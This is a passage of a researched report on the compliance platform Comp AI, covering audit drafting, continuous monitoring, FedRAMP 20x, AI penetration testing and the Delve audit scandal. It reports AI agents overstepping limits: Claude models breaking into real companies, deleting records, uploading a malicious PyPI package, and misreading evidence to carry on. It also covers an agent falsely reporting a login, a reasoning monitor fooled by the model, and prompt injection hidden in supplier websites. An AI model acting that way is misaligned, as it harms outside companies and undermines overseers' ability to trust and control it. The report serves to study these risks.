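A supplier could also try to influence the rating by hiding text on its website that tells any AI system to rate the company as low risk. This is called prompt injection, and language models sometimes follow such instructions. CodeDocs Vault found no defence against it in the code that handles documents uploaded by users. Text copied from a supplier's website reaches the model in much the same way, so the weakness probably applies there too.

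The software also uses the onboarding answers and the customer's website to draft text for the auditor, including the company's background, services, critical suppliers and a description of its system. According to CodeDocs Vault, the model's instructions include "NEVER mention missing information" and a ban on words such as "may" and "likely". If the customer never explained how it backs up its data, a model following these instructions would leave backups out and write confidently about everything else, so the draft would look complete.

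Comp AI uses the opposite rule when a model answers security questionnaires from a customer's prospective buyers. The model must reply "N/A - no evidence found" if the customer's documents do not contain the answer. Using this rule for the auditor's text too would make gaps easier to find and would better fit Comp AI's claim that it surfaces failures. The customer's managers most need to know what the draft leaves out, because they have to vouch for the system description in the final report.

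### What outsiders can check in the code

About 99% of Comp AI's code is under AGPLv3 and the remaining 1% needs a commercial licence, according to a copy of the project's own description from April 2026 on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. Comp AI says it has moved features from the commercial part to the open part.

According to an early copy of Comp AI's set-up instructions, AGPLv3 requires anyone who changes and distributes the code, or runs it as an online service, to give users the source. A competitor therefore can't improve the code in private and sell the result as its own online service unless it buys a commercial licence.

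Because Comp AI publishes its code, a programmer can see what a built-in check reads, what counts as a pass and which instructions the language models receive. The questions above about templates and the auditor's text came from people or machines reading that code. Outsiders can't read Vanta's or Drata's code to raise the same questions about their products. Comp AI also cites its GitHub stars, which numbered about 1,500 in April 2026, but users can star a project without reading its code, so the number doesn't show how many people have examined it.

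The public code shows only part of how Comp AI works, though. Most customers use the version that Comp AI hosts, which may not be identical to the public code. OpenAI and Anthropic run the main language models on their own computers, so a reader can see the instructions the models receive but cannot predict every answer. The code also doesn't show whether a customer answered the onboarding questions truthfully, how much work Comp AI's specialists do by hand, or how carefully the auditor looked at the evidence. Comp AI says that readers can verify its claims in its code, its documentation or its auditors' records. Its figures for completed audits depend on the auditors' records, which outsiders can't simply look up.

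Running the software on one's own servers would settle the first of these doubts, and a reviewer quoted in Comp AI's advertising says their company did so. Self-hosting takes some skill, and in April 2026 the project still listed its instructions for two common deployment methods as "coming soon". Its set-up guide for developers also suggests writing certain login credentials directly into the code if the normal settings fail to load. Security reviewers usually object to that because anyone who can read the code can then read the credentials.

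### What "in days" can mean

Comp AI's claims about speed have become more careful. The older advertisement promised to make companies "SOC 2 compliant in 14 days" and ready for a Type I audit in 24 hours. The current comparison with Drata gives average times to become audit-ready of about 10 days for Type I and 14 days for Type II. But the company still promises compliance "in days" in its Series A announcement.

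A small company that keeps everything in a few modern cloud services could plausibly become audit-ready in two weeks. Connecting the accounts takes minutes, the drafts arrive quickly, and employees can turn on disk encryption or multi-factor login in an afternoon. The evidence comes mainly from customers whom Comp AI chose to quote. Papermark, which makes document-sharing software, took 11 days. Daniel Rascon, the chief technology officer of Persona AI, says in the older advertisement that switching from Vanta took "a couple of days", but in a newer one he says it took two weeks. He also says Persona AI was already 30% to 40% of the way through when it switched.

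A Type I report could follow soon afterwards because it has no observation period, though the auditor still has to examine the controls and write the report. One reviewer in Comp AI's advertising, a software engineering intern, says their company got its Type I "in like 1 day". This matches Comp AI's own claim at the time if the reviewer means the preparation. But if an accounting firm examined a company and issued a report within a day, customers would have good reason to ask what the examination covered.

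A Type II report takes longer because of its observation period. If the company reviews its users' access every quarter, the auditor needs a quarter in which somebody did the review. An agent can collect the record within seconds, but only after the review is done. In principle, the period can be in the past, so a company that has run its controls properly for six months and kept the records might get a report fairly quickly, but a start-up that approved its first policies last week has no such history.

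Comp AI's proposal schedules the trust portal within 24 hours, the start of the audit period after two weeks, the end of the penetration test after four weeks and "You're compliant!" after twelve. Twelve weeks looks too short for a typical Type II report. A customer that signed up on 1 January would start its audit period on 15 January and be "compliant" on 26 March, but even a three-month period would run until mid-April, and the auditor would then need time to finish testing and write the report. The proposal doesn't specify the type of report, so the twelve weeks may refer to a Type I, or to a Type II with an unusually short period.

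In its April 2026 statement, about a year after its stated launch date, Comp AI said its more than 630 customers had 63 completed Type I reports and 109 completed Type II reports. It also cited 176 completed Type II audits in the same statement, without explaining the difference. By either figure, most customers did not yet have a Type II report, although some may have wanted only ISO 27001 or HIPAA, and others were presumably still in their audit period.

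Auditors recorded 2,327 exceptions in those 176 audits, or about 13 per audit. Comp AI cites this as a sign that the audits are real. Customers who were "audit-ready" still had a fair number of failures, which is normal for Type II reports.

Security managers also have doubts about fast certification, according to a survey published in June 2026. The most alarming account of the survey is Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*, but other reports describe a milder finding. Tarre (2026) writes in *UK cybersecurity managers doubt fast-track certification* that 87% of 251 managers in Britain believe the speed of certification affects its credibility. A manager could believe this without thinking that a quick programme makes a company less safe, and the survey collected opinions rather than data on breaches.

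The sponsor, IO (formerly ISMS.online), also has an interest in the answer, because it sells its own compliance software and presents itself as a specialist in business resilience. Sims reports in Security Matters that IO complains a company can rush through an automated programme, get its certificate and still be unprepared for the next incident, though IO does not argue that speed is dishonest. The complaint fairly describes the risk for a founder who approves 30 policies without reading them. It applies less to a company that used the software to find and fix its weak settings early.

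## From a yearly audit to continuous monitoring and security testing

Comp AI wants to fill the gap between audits. In an example reported by Dina, Lewis Carhart describes a company that adopts an AI agent two weeks after its audit. Suppose the company gets its SOC 2 report on 1 March, and an engineer then gives the agent access to the customer database so that it can answer support requests. A customer who reads the report in June will learn nothing about the agent, and the auditor may not check the database's access list again until the following winter.

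Comp AI plans to do both monitoring and security testing, which are separate jobs. Monitoring checks a system against existing rules, while security testing looks for ways to break in that those rules don't cover.

### How continuous monitoring works

In Carhart's example, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The company sets a desired state, which is a rule precise enough for a program to test. Here, the rule is that only six named accounts can read the customer database.
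2. On a schedule, the platform uses an integration to fetch the list of accounts that can read the database.
3. The platform detects a change, because the list now has seven accounts. The seventh belongs to the new agent.
4. The platform alerts whoever is responsible for the database. That person has to find out whether the new account belongs to an approved project or an intruder, since the list could look the same either way.
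5. If nobody approved the access, the person or the software repairs the fault by removing it. If the agent has a legitimate purpose, the company can limit it to the records it needs and add it to the rule.
6. The platform records when the check failed, who dealt with the failure and when the check passed again. The auditor can use this record for the next Type II report.

Engineers call a departure from the desired state "drift". The check finds it easily here because the engineer created a new account for the agent. If the engineer had let the agent use an existing account, the list would still show six names and the check would pass. The check would also miss a copy of the customer data in a system that nobody had connected to the platform. AI agents make both problems more likely because an employee can set up an agent in an afternoon with their own login.

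A company can make a failed check pass by repairing the fault or by loosening the rule it tests, and loosening the rule is usually quicker. An auditor who relies on the monitoring record therefore needs to see who changed each rule and why, as well as the results.

### What more frequent checks achieve

If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time between two checks and lasts until the next check finds it, it will last half the interval on average. That is about six months with yearly checks and half a day with daily checks.

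This calculation covers only the time it takes to find the fault. If the company then needs ten days to repair it, moving from a yearly check to a daily one cuts the average total from about 192 days to 10.5. Replacing the daily check with an instant one would save only another half-day. QuesTek already had a monitoring platform, so more frequent checks would have done little for it unless somebody had also fixed the problems faster.

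Instant checks help most with brief faults. If an employee opens a storage folder to the internet for two hours, a daily check has a one in twelve chance of running in that time. Somebody could copy the files before the employee closes the folder, and the next check would still pass.

Software can also examine every case, whereas auditors often examine a sample. Suppose a company made 250 changes to its systems in a year, and five of them broke its rule that a colleague must approve each change. The auditor picks 25 changes at random. The first of the five bad changes has a 225 in 250 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 224 in 249 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all five is:

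225/250 × 224/249 × 223/248 × 222/247 × 221/246 ≈ 0.59

So the auditor would find no exceptions about 59% of the time. Doubling the sample to 50 would reduce this to about 32%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad change, the auditor would have to inspect 112 of the 250, which few clients would want to pay for. A program could compare all 250 with the approval records in seconds.

This isn't necessarily a failure of the audit, because the company followed its rule 98% of the time and an auditor can reasonably conclude from a sample of 25 that the control mostly worked. A customer might still want to know about the five exceptions, especially if one of them gave an AI agent access to customer data.

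### What software cannot check

Software can check a control when the answer is a value in a connected system, but many controls also involve a judgement that isn't recorded in any setting.

| Control | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access to customer data | Which accounts have access | Whether each account needs it |
| Code changes | Whether a colleague approved each one | Whether an emergency justified skipping approval |
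| Staff training | Who finished the course | Whether staff would recognise a fraudulent phone call |
| Board oversight | Whether somebody uploaded the minutes | Whether the directors understood the risks they discussed |

The middle column is almost worthless as evidence of board oversight. A board could spend two minutes on security every quarter, file perfect meeting minutes and pass every check. A language model could read the minutes and point out how short the discussion was, but the minutes would still be its only evidence. Many of the controls on policies and procedures have the same limitation.

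More frequent checks also add little when the answer rarely changes. Checking every hour whether the board met this quarter would produce more than 2,000 results but no more information than one check at the end.

### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is trying out continuous checks on its own suppliers. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services before agencies use them, has traditionally relied on yearly manual assessments and long written descriptions of each supplier's controls. In March 2025 the government announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in which suppliers use software to show that their security works. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that automated checks could do most of the assessment continuously for simple cloud services, provided FedRAMP stopped asking for a written description of every control.

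Under 20x, a supplier has to meet a list of briefly stated outcomes. The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), includes many that software can test, such as whether the supplier logs changes to its service and reviews its settings for drift. Others need judgement, such as whether executives support the security goals, staff training works and security spending is effective. In the second pilot, according to AWS, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, and people could check the rest.

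The rules for that pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required suppliers to check their machines at least every seven days, or every three days under a stricter version, and everything else at least every three months. A machine fault would therefore last 3.5 days on average before a check found it, or 1.5 days under the stricter version. Comp AI's built-in checks already run daily, which is more often than the pilot required, and real-time monitoring would go well beyond that.

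The same rules fit other parts of Comp AI's method less well. Assessors must not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced them. A screenshot from Comp AI's browser agent would therefore not count as proof that a setting is correct, and the assessor would have to examine how the agent finds and captures the page. Assessors must also test whether the supplier's checks are complete and cover every system in scope. If a check stops working, the supplier has to treat that as a vulnerability, which is sensible because the lack of alerts can easily be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong.

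FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions in the first pilot, which ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP had expected fewer and finished reviewing only 13 in that time. Compliance software was the largest category among the submissions. FedRAMP concluded that the new method could show a supplier's security "in near real time" and improve it, but that independent assessors would have to completely change how they work. It also found that no participants wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2. Perhaps SOC 2 reports contain little of what 20x requires, although companies that volunteer for a pilot may just prefer to start afresh.

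The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, applied the method to more sensitive systems and drew 14 qualifying submissions. By 27 April, FedRAMP (2026) had authorised the first group, limited to three participants, and six more suppliers. Reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the supplier's checks and when the supplier had clearly defined what counted as a failure. Comp AI's public code could therefore be an advantage. But the assessors were unsure how deeply to test, which is a serious gap because the system depends on someone verifying the suppliers' checks.

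FedRAMP began opening the new route to ordinary applications on 3 August, starting with Class A, its entry-level certification, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. At Class C, which is close to the old "moderate" level, five indicators become compulsory, according to Secureframe, a compliance software company that took part in the second pilot. One requires software to enforce the intended state automatically, so the software must correct departures from that state as well as detect them.

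*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the search company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification. By then, seven products had Class A certifications, 12 had pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot certifications at Class C. No product had a full Class B certification or any 20x certification at Class D, the highest level. But interest is growing quickly. FedRAMP received nearly 30 listing forms in July (FedRAMP, 2026), and by November nearly 100 products had started the process.

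These results show that suppliers can build automated checks and that a government reviewer will accept them. They don't show that the suppliers have fewer breaches or repair faults sooner, because neither recap compares 20x suppliers with those on the old route. Will notes that FedRAMP also lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the products from the pilots. The government will still stop taking new applications under the old route on 11 June 2027 and plans to retire existing authorisations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

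FedRAMP has also kept an annual independent assessment for 20x suppliers in its 2026 certification rules, and its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) adds a report to customers every three months. For a company like the one in Carhart's example, the quarterly report may be the more useful change, because customers would hear about the year's events before the next audit.

### Penetration tests by AI agents

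Penetration testers often get in by combining weaknesses that look harmless on their own. A monitoring check might confirm that every employee uses multi-factor login, while a tester finds an old server that lets anyone reset a password. Companies have usually run these tests only occasionally because skilled testers are expensive. Fortune (2026) puts the traditional price of a test at about $30,000 for two weeks' work, somewhat above Comp AI's own estimate.

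Several start-ups now sell continuous security testing by AI agents. RunSybil's agent attacks live applications and documents the weaknesses it finds "without humans in the loop", according to a March article in Fortune (2026). Continuous testing could suit a company that changes its software every day, if the agent finds what a good human tester would find and doesn't raise too many false alarms.

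*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a real university network with about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each, asked them to work for at least ten hours and gave them ordinary student accounts. They then gave several AI agents the same task. These included their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They scored each finding for its severity and the skill it required.

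The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two versions with different language models. The better version came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) were valid. The other version, which used GPT-5 throughout, beat five of the professionals. It also submitted 11 findings, but only six (55%) were valid. Older agent systems did worse. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, refused the task.

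The professionals raised far fewer false alarms. The study's percentages imply that two of their 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of ARTEMIS's 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server replied "200 OK", which means a page loaded. The page was the login screen again. A person using a browser would have seen this at once, but ARTEMIS worked through text commands.

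This also made ARTEMIS miss a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. The weakness gave access to Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the page and moved on. However, it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load it. In a follow-up, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Apparently, it could exploit these weaknesses but had trouble locating them without hints.

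The cost advantage is smaller than it first appears. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but five of the $18 version's 11 findings were false alarms. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the university IT staff who monitored the network. However, the $60 is based on an average salary, and a security firm would charge clients considerably more.

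One network and ten professionals are too few to show how agents and people compare in general. Normal tests last one to two weeks, so the professionals had less time than usual. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Both ARTEMIS versions ran on models from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model exposed thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Fortune. The browser problem has probably shrunk, since newer agents are better at using a screen. A current agent would probably rank higher on the same network, but a buyer can't learn from the study how many false alarms it would raise.

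### When agents attack the wrong systems

A more capable agent can also do more damage if it attacks a system it has no permission to test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

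In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same mistake could easily happen in commercial testing, because Comp AI's customers include companies named Dub, Primer and Inference, and other businesses could well have similar names.

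The incident with Claude Mythos 5 worries Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

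On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It first attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and by pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is a clear improvement but still more often than any company would accept from a human tester.

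These conditions were extreme, because the exercise had no solution within its intended limits and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic found that one of those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. But a company that sells penetration tests may need to relax such safeguards, because its agents have to carry out attacks. It also can't cut the agents off from the internet if its customers' products are online. In this respect, commercial testing is closer to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

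Clear limits help. In the university study, the researchers listed the permitted systems, and no agent went outside them. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it had no authorisation. But a testing company shouldn't depend on the model to respect the limits. It can use a firewall to block every address not on the customer's list, and let a person stop the test. An automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning is a weaker protection, because when Anthropic tried one on the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

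### What Comp AI sells now and what it plans

Comp AI already sells a good part of the monitoring. Its plans, as described in the Series A announcement, mostly extend what it has.

| Task | On sale now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faults | Daily checks of connected systems and hourly checks of computers | Real-time monitoring |
| Testing controls | Scheduled checks that mark tasks as done | Continuous validation by AI agents |
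| Repairing faults | Fixes for some cloud settings, once a user approves | Software that acts on risks in real time |
| Security testing | A penetration test as part of the managed service | Testing across applications and infrastructure |

Comp AI gives no launch dates for the planned features and does not define "real time". The biggest change will probably be in how fixes are made. Today a user has to approve each one, but Carhart wants software that can "act as risk changes". If that means removing an AI agent's access to the customer database without asking anyone, the software could stop a leak within seconds. It could also shut down a support service the company approved the day before but forgot to add to the rules.

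In security testing, Comp AI will compete with specialists that have more money to spend on it. RunSybil has raised $40 million, and another start-up, called simply A, has raised $37 million for agents that continuously attack their customers' systems and fix what they find. Comp AI's $34 million must also pay for monitoring and its other plans, including a larger sales team. It might do better to buy the testing from a specialist and concentrate on connecting the results to its customers' controls, where it already has the integrations.

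## Auditor independence and the Delve case

An independent accounting firm has to judge Comp AI's evidence, however the company collects it. In March 2026, an anonymous customer of Delve, Comp AI's closest rival, published a post written with people at other client companies. The post, *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and giving customers false evidence.

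### What a platform may and may not do

The AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct requires an accountant who examines a company for SOC 2 to be independent of it. The accountant can't have built or run the controls, and must choose the tests and reach the conclusions without anyone else deciding the outcome. A platform can still do much of the work around the examination. Deepdelver explains who is responsible for each part of a report, and QuesTek's report divides responsibility the same way.

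| Part of the report | Who is responsible | What a platform may do |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | Nothing |
| Management's assertion | The company | Pass on a template |
| Description of the system | The company | Draft text for the company to correct |
| List of controls | The company | Suggest controls |
| Tests and results | The auditor | Organise the evidence the auditor will examine |

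Comp AI's software drafts the description of the customer's system, which the rules allow if the customer's managers check it. They would not allow the software to write "no exceptions noted" beside a control, because that is the auditor's conclusion after testing the control.

An auditor who writes the whole opinion can still lack independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) applies the Code to auditors who do business with compliance platforms and describes two main threats. One is undue influence, where the platform presses the auditor to give up its own judgement, for example through a contract that fixes the completion date. The other is self-interest. Suppose a small firm does 200 SOC 2 audits a year and one platform sends it 160 of them. If the platform dislikes the firm's reports and sends its customers elsewhere, the firm loses 80% of this work, so the partners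 have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

Referrals are still allowed, but the auditor has to identify any threats to its independence, judge how serious they are and add safeguards. It must turn down the work if the safeguards aren't enough. If anyone pays for a referral, the auditor may have to tell the client in writing.

The guidance is stricter about fees, which the auditor must set itself, though it may charge less if it knows the platform well and can work faster. If the platform controls the fee or ties it to other services, the auditor's independence may be impaired. A contract can also break the rules if it makes the auditor pay the platform for evidence or stops the auditor from telling the client about problems. The auditor remains responsible for advertising that a platform does on its behalf, so a platform's promise of a "100% pass rate" can put the auditor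 in breach of the Code.

Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* discusses an earlier AICPA alert about the "self-review threat", which arises when an auditor relies on information generated by its business partner's software. The AICPA had also noticed that some platforms listed auditors that did not appear to be licensed accounting firms.

### What the leaked reports contained

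In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. Deepdelver searched the text of the leaked files, which included 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type II.

The same sentence about endpoint security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, as did a vague sentence that listed "networking devices, virtual servers, etc." as part of the customer's infrastructure. A shared grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The widely repeated claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical comes from searches for these passages. The matches show that the reports came from one template, but Deepdelver found the endpoint security sentence in the description of the system, for which a platform may supply a template.

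The findings about the auditor's part of the reports are more serious. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had added its signature, a description of its business or a network diagram. Deepdelver also found the same tests and results throughout the Type II reports. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. They gave the same kind of reason for security incidents and changes in key staff roles.

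That is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 700 billion (0.9^259). Even at 99% per company, it would be only about 7%. The result for one control on cyber insurance was also about security incidents instead of whether the company had any insurance.

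The main weakness in this evidence is that the leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could have corrected them before signing. Deepdelver relies heavily on the lead writer's experience for what happened after the drafts. The writer's company had no daily backups, contractors or board meetings, but according to the post, every Type II report from Delve's usual auditor recorded successful checks of all three.

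Deepdelver also compared 322 public trust pages that Delve hosted for SOC 2 customers. Of these, 321 listed the same 51 controls, and the other included some GDPR controls. Hundreds of small software companies could adopt the same controls, so identical lists don't prove that the claims were false. But the page for the writer's company was filled in before the company had done any work, and it listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place.

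According to the post, customers could accept ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and accounts of security exercises with a click, and Delve marked training and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done neither. The writer's company spent about four hours on the process, plus two hours per employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do the work properly. The writer admits the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. That admission makes the post more credible, but the company's own role also gives it a reason to blame Delve.

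The post claims that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms. It alleges that both firms operated mainly from India behind American shell companies and signed whatever Delve sent them.

### Delve's denial and apology

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects all of this. Delve says it provides a draft report, and licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final one. It attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supplied. Delve also says customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network, and were responsible for correcting the draft minutes and policies.

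Some of Delve's explanation is reasonable. Customers of any platform will end up with similar controls, and a template for board minutes is harmless unless somebody uses it to document a meeting that never happened. But standard controls can't explain identical test results. Delve also doesn't explain why drafts contained an auditor's conclusions when, by its own account, the draft comes before the auditor's tests.

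Delve's tone had changed by April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers and conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, began removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and promised customers direct contact with their auditors. It also stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These changes address the problems Deepdelver described, though a company losing its customers' trust might make them even if the accusations were false.

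Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign, and said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet. In December, Kaushik had told customers that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both explanations could be true, since an attacker can copy a file that an employee has left publicly accessible, but neither would establish who wrote the auditors' conclusions.

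The post also accused Delve of passing off another company's open-source tool as its own. Kaushik replied that the tool's licence allows commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt it. This is a stronger defence against theft than against dishonesty, because the post's writer recalls Delve's staff saying they had built the tool "from the ground up".

A Delve employee came forward with more material on 28 March, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) describes screenshots of an internal report generator and a recorded conversation about whether an audit firm had reviewed any evidence. Captain Compliance sells compliance software, promotes Delve's rival Drata and presents many of the allegations as fact, so its account needs independent confirmation.

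Sherry reported in *The Delve scandal*, for the business magazine Inc., that technology companies had already begun to distance themselves from Delve. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, then dropped it. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked the company to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. That explanation does not establish what happened in the audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the departure as quiet.

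### The legal position

As far as public reports show, no court or regulator has ruled on the accusations. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about "a compliance vendor", but its notice doesn't identify the vendor or give an outcome. The AICPA can discipline auditors who are its members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

Delve is also a defendant in a federal lawsuit, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, according to compliancehub.wiki. Mercor recruits experts who help train AI models. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used, and then stole data about more than 40,000 contractors. Contractors filed five lawsuits in the first week of April, according to Captain Compliance. One names Delve because LiteLLM's developer, Berrie AI, had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification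 through Delve.

Linking that report to the theft could be difficult. The attackers stole a LiteLLM developer's login by compromising a separate security tool, and the malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes. A careful audit might not have prevented the attack. Programmers also often install free libraries without asking for a SOC 2 report, so Mercor may never have relied on Berrie AI's.

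Delve's customers face a more direct problem, because they passed its reports on to others. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, one public company reportedly relied on a Delve report when it cited a SOC 2 Type II audit in its SEC filings. Customers that handle health records could face HIPAA penalties if they lack the safeguards they claimed to have, even if they believed the report.

### The accusation against Comp AI

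Deepdelver ends with a short postscript about Comp AI. Several of Delve's competitors had contacted the group to win its business, and the writer found Comp AI's emails especially aggressive. The writer describes Comp AI as working in an "eerily similar way to Delve" for even less, $500 a month, and as having a reputation for similar practices.

The postscript offers little to support this. It includes no audit reports from Comp AI's customers, no comparison of their trust pages and no example of a conclusion written before an audit. Even the point about price is doubtful, since $500 a month comes to $6,000 a year, the same as Delve's final offer to the writer's company, which included ISO 27001 and a penetration test.

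In April, Comp AI published a statement about the Delve affair that did not mention the accusation against Comp AI itself. Its *Looking for a Delve alternative*, an advertisement aimed at Delve's customers, lists Deepdelver's post as further reading but does not mention the postscript. The advertisement also puts Delve's price at $20,000 to $80,000 a year, with the audit and penetration test extra, which is very different from the offer described in the post.

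According to Comp AI's April statement, its customers' Type II audits typically found 8 to 17 exceptions, and a customer at the 90th percentile had about three times as many as one at the 10th. The numbers would hardly vary if the auditors had signed copies of a single template. The spread is therefore evidence against the accusation of copied results, provided the figures are right, which outsiders can't check.

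Comp AI also says its trust portals show only controls that are currently passing, so a control disappears from the page if its check fails. This is better than a fixed list, and programmers can look for the rule in the public code. But a buyer sees only a shorter list, with no sign that something has failed.

Repeating Deepdelver's searches on Comp AI's customers would be a much better test. A large business that has received reports from several of these customers could compare the auditors' tests and results in an afternoon. It should expect similar controls, but it would have reason to worry if every company had the same sample sizes and exceptions.

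### Who chooses and pays Comp AI's auditors

Comp AI promises Delve's customers "any accredited auditor you choose". In the same advertisement, it offers "Audit and pen test bundled in" and criticises Delve for often bundling partner auditors. Presumably customers can either take the package or bring their own auditor, but Comp AI doesn't explain in the advertisement how the second option affects the price. A completely free choice at a fixed price is unlikely, because somebody would have to pay the difference if, for example, the package cost $10,000 and the customer picked a firm that charged $25,000.

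A customer who finds an auditor, signs a contract with it and pays it directly has little reason to worry about its independence, since Comp AI would only supply the evidence. In the package, the customer pays Comp AI, and part of that money goes to the auditor. Comp AI's April statement refers to "our auditors", which may be loose wording but suggests that the company regularly works with the same firms.

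The most important question about the package is who sets the audit fee. If the auditor studies each customer and quotes its own price, and Comp AI builds the package around that quote, the arrangement could be acceptable with suitable safeguards. If Comp AI offers auditors a take-it-or-leave-it flat fee, it has the kind of control that the Journal of Accountancy warns may impair independence. Comp AI quotes customers a price on a 20-minute sales call, so the auditor probably has little chance to assess the customer first. But the fee could come from the auditor's own price list, and Comp AI has not published its terms with auditors.

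The managed service raises another difficulty, because an auditor may have to be independent of the platform as well as the customer if the platform is responsible for part of what the auditor examines. This depends on what the platform does and what the audit covers. Collecting screenshots probably wouldn't be enough to require that independence, but the case for requiring it would be stronger if Comp AI's staff or software ran a control, such as removing former employees' access. An auditor that receives most of its work from Comp AI would then find it hard to claim independence.

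Comp AI's older advertising, which offered a refund for failed audits and claimed a perfect pass record, is also hard to reconcile with the Code. The AICPA can't discipline a software company for this, but it can discipline a member who let Comp AI make such promises about the member's audits. Comp AI's newer, narrower guarantee mostly avoids this conflict.

Customers can ask the audit firm itself who set its fee, whether it can extend the deadline and how much of its SOC 2 work comes from Comp AI, all of which an independent firm should be able to answer easily.

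### How the accounting profession has responded

Some auditors had complained about identical reports before the Delve post appeared. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) quoted Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, who said that any five reports from some providers differ only in the logo. Some platforms allude in their advertising to thousands of reports a year, although the accounting firms that sign them are often small.

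In April, AICPA staff published *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), which covers common arrangements between auditors and platforms and the threats those arrangements pose. Clarified independence rules for this type of audit took effect on 15 June, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Code of professional conduct*.

The most practical change is to peer review, in which outside reviewers inspect an accounting firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert sent to reviewers in May. An audit does not meet professional standards if it isn't designed around the client's own risks and so has the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests as other audits. The alert suggests that reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, compare several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners.

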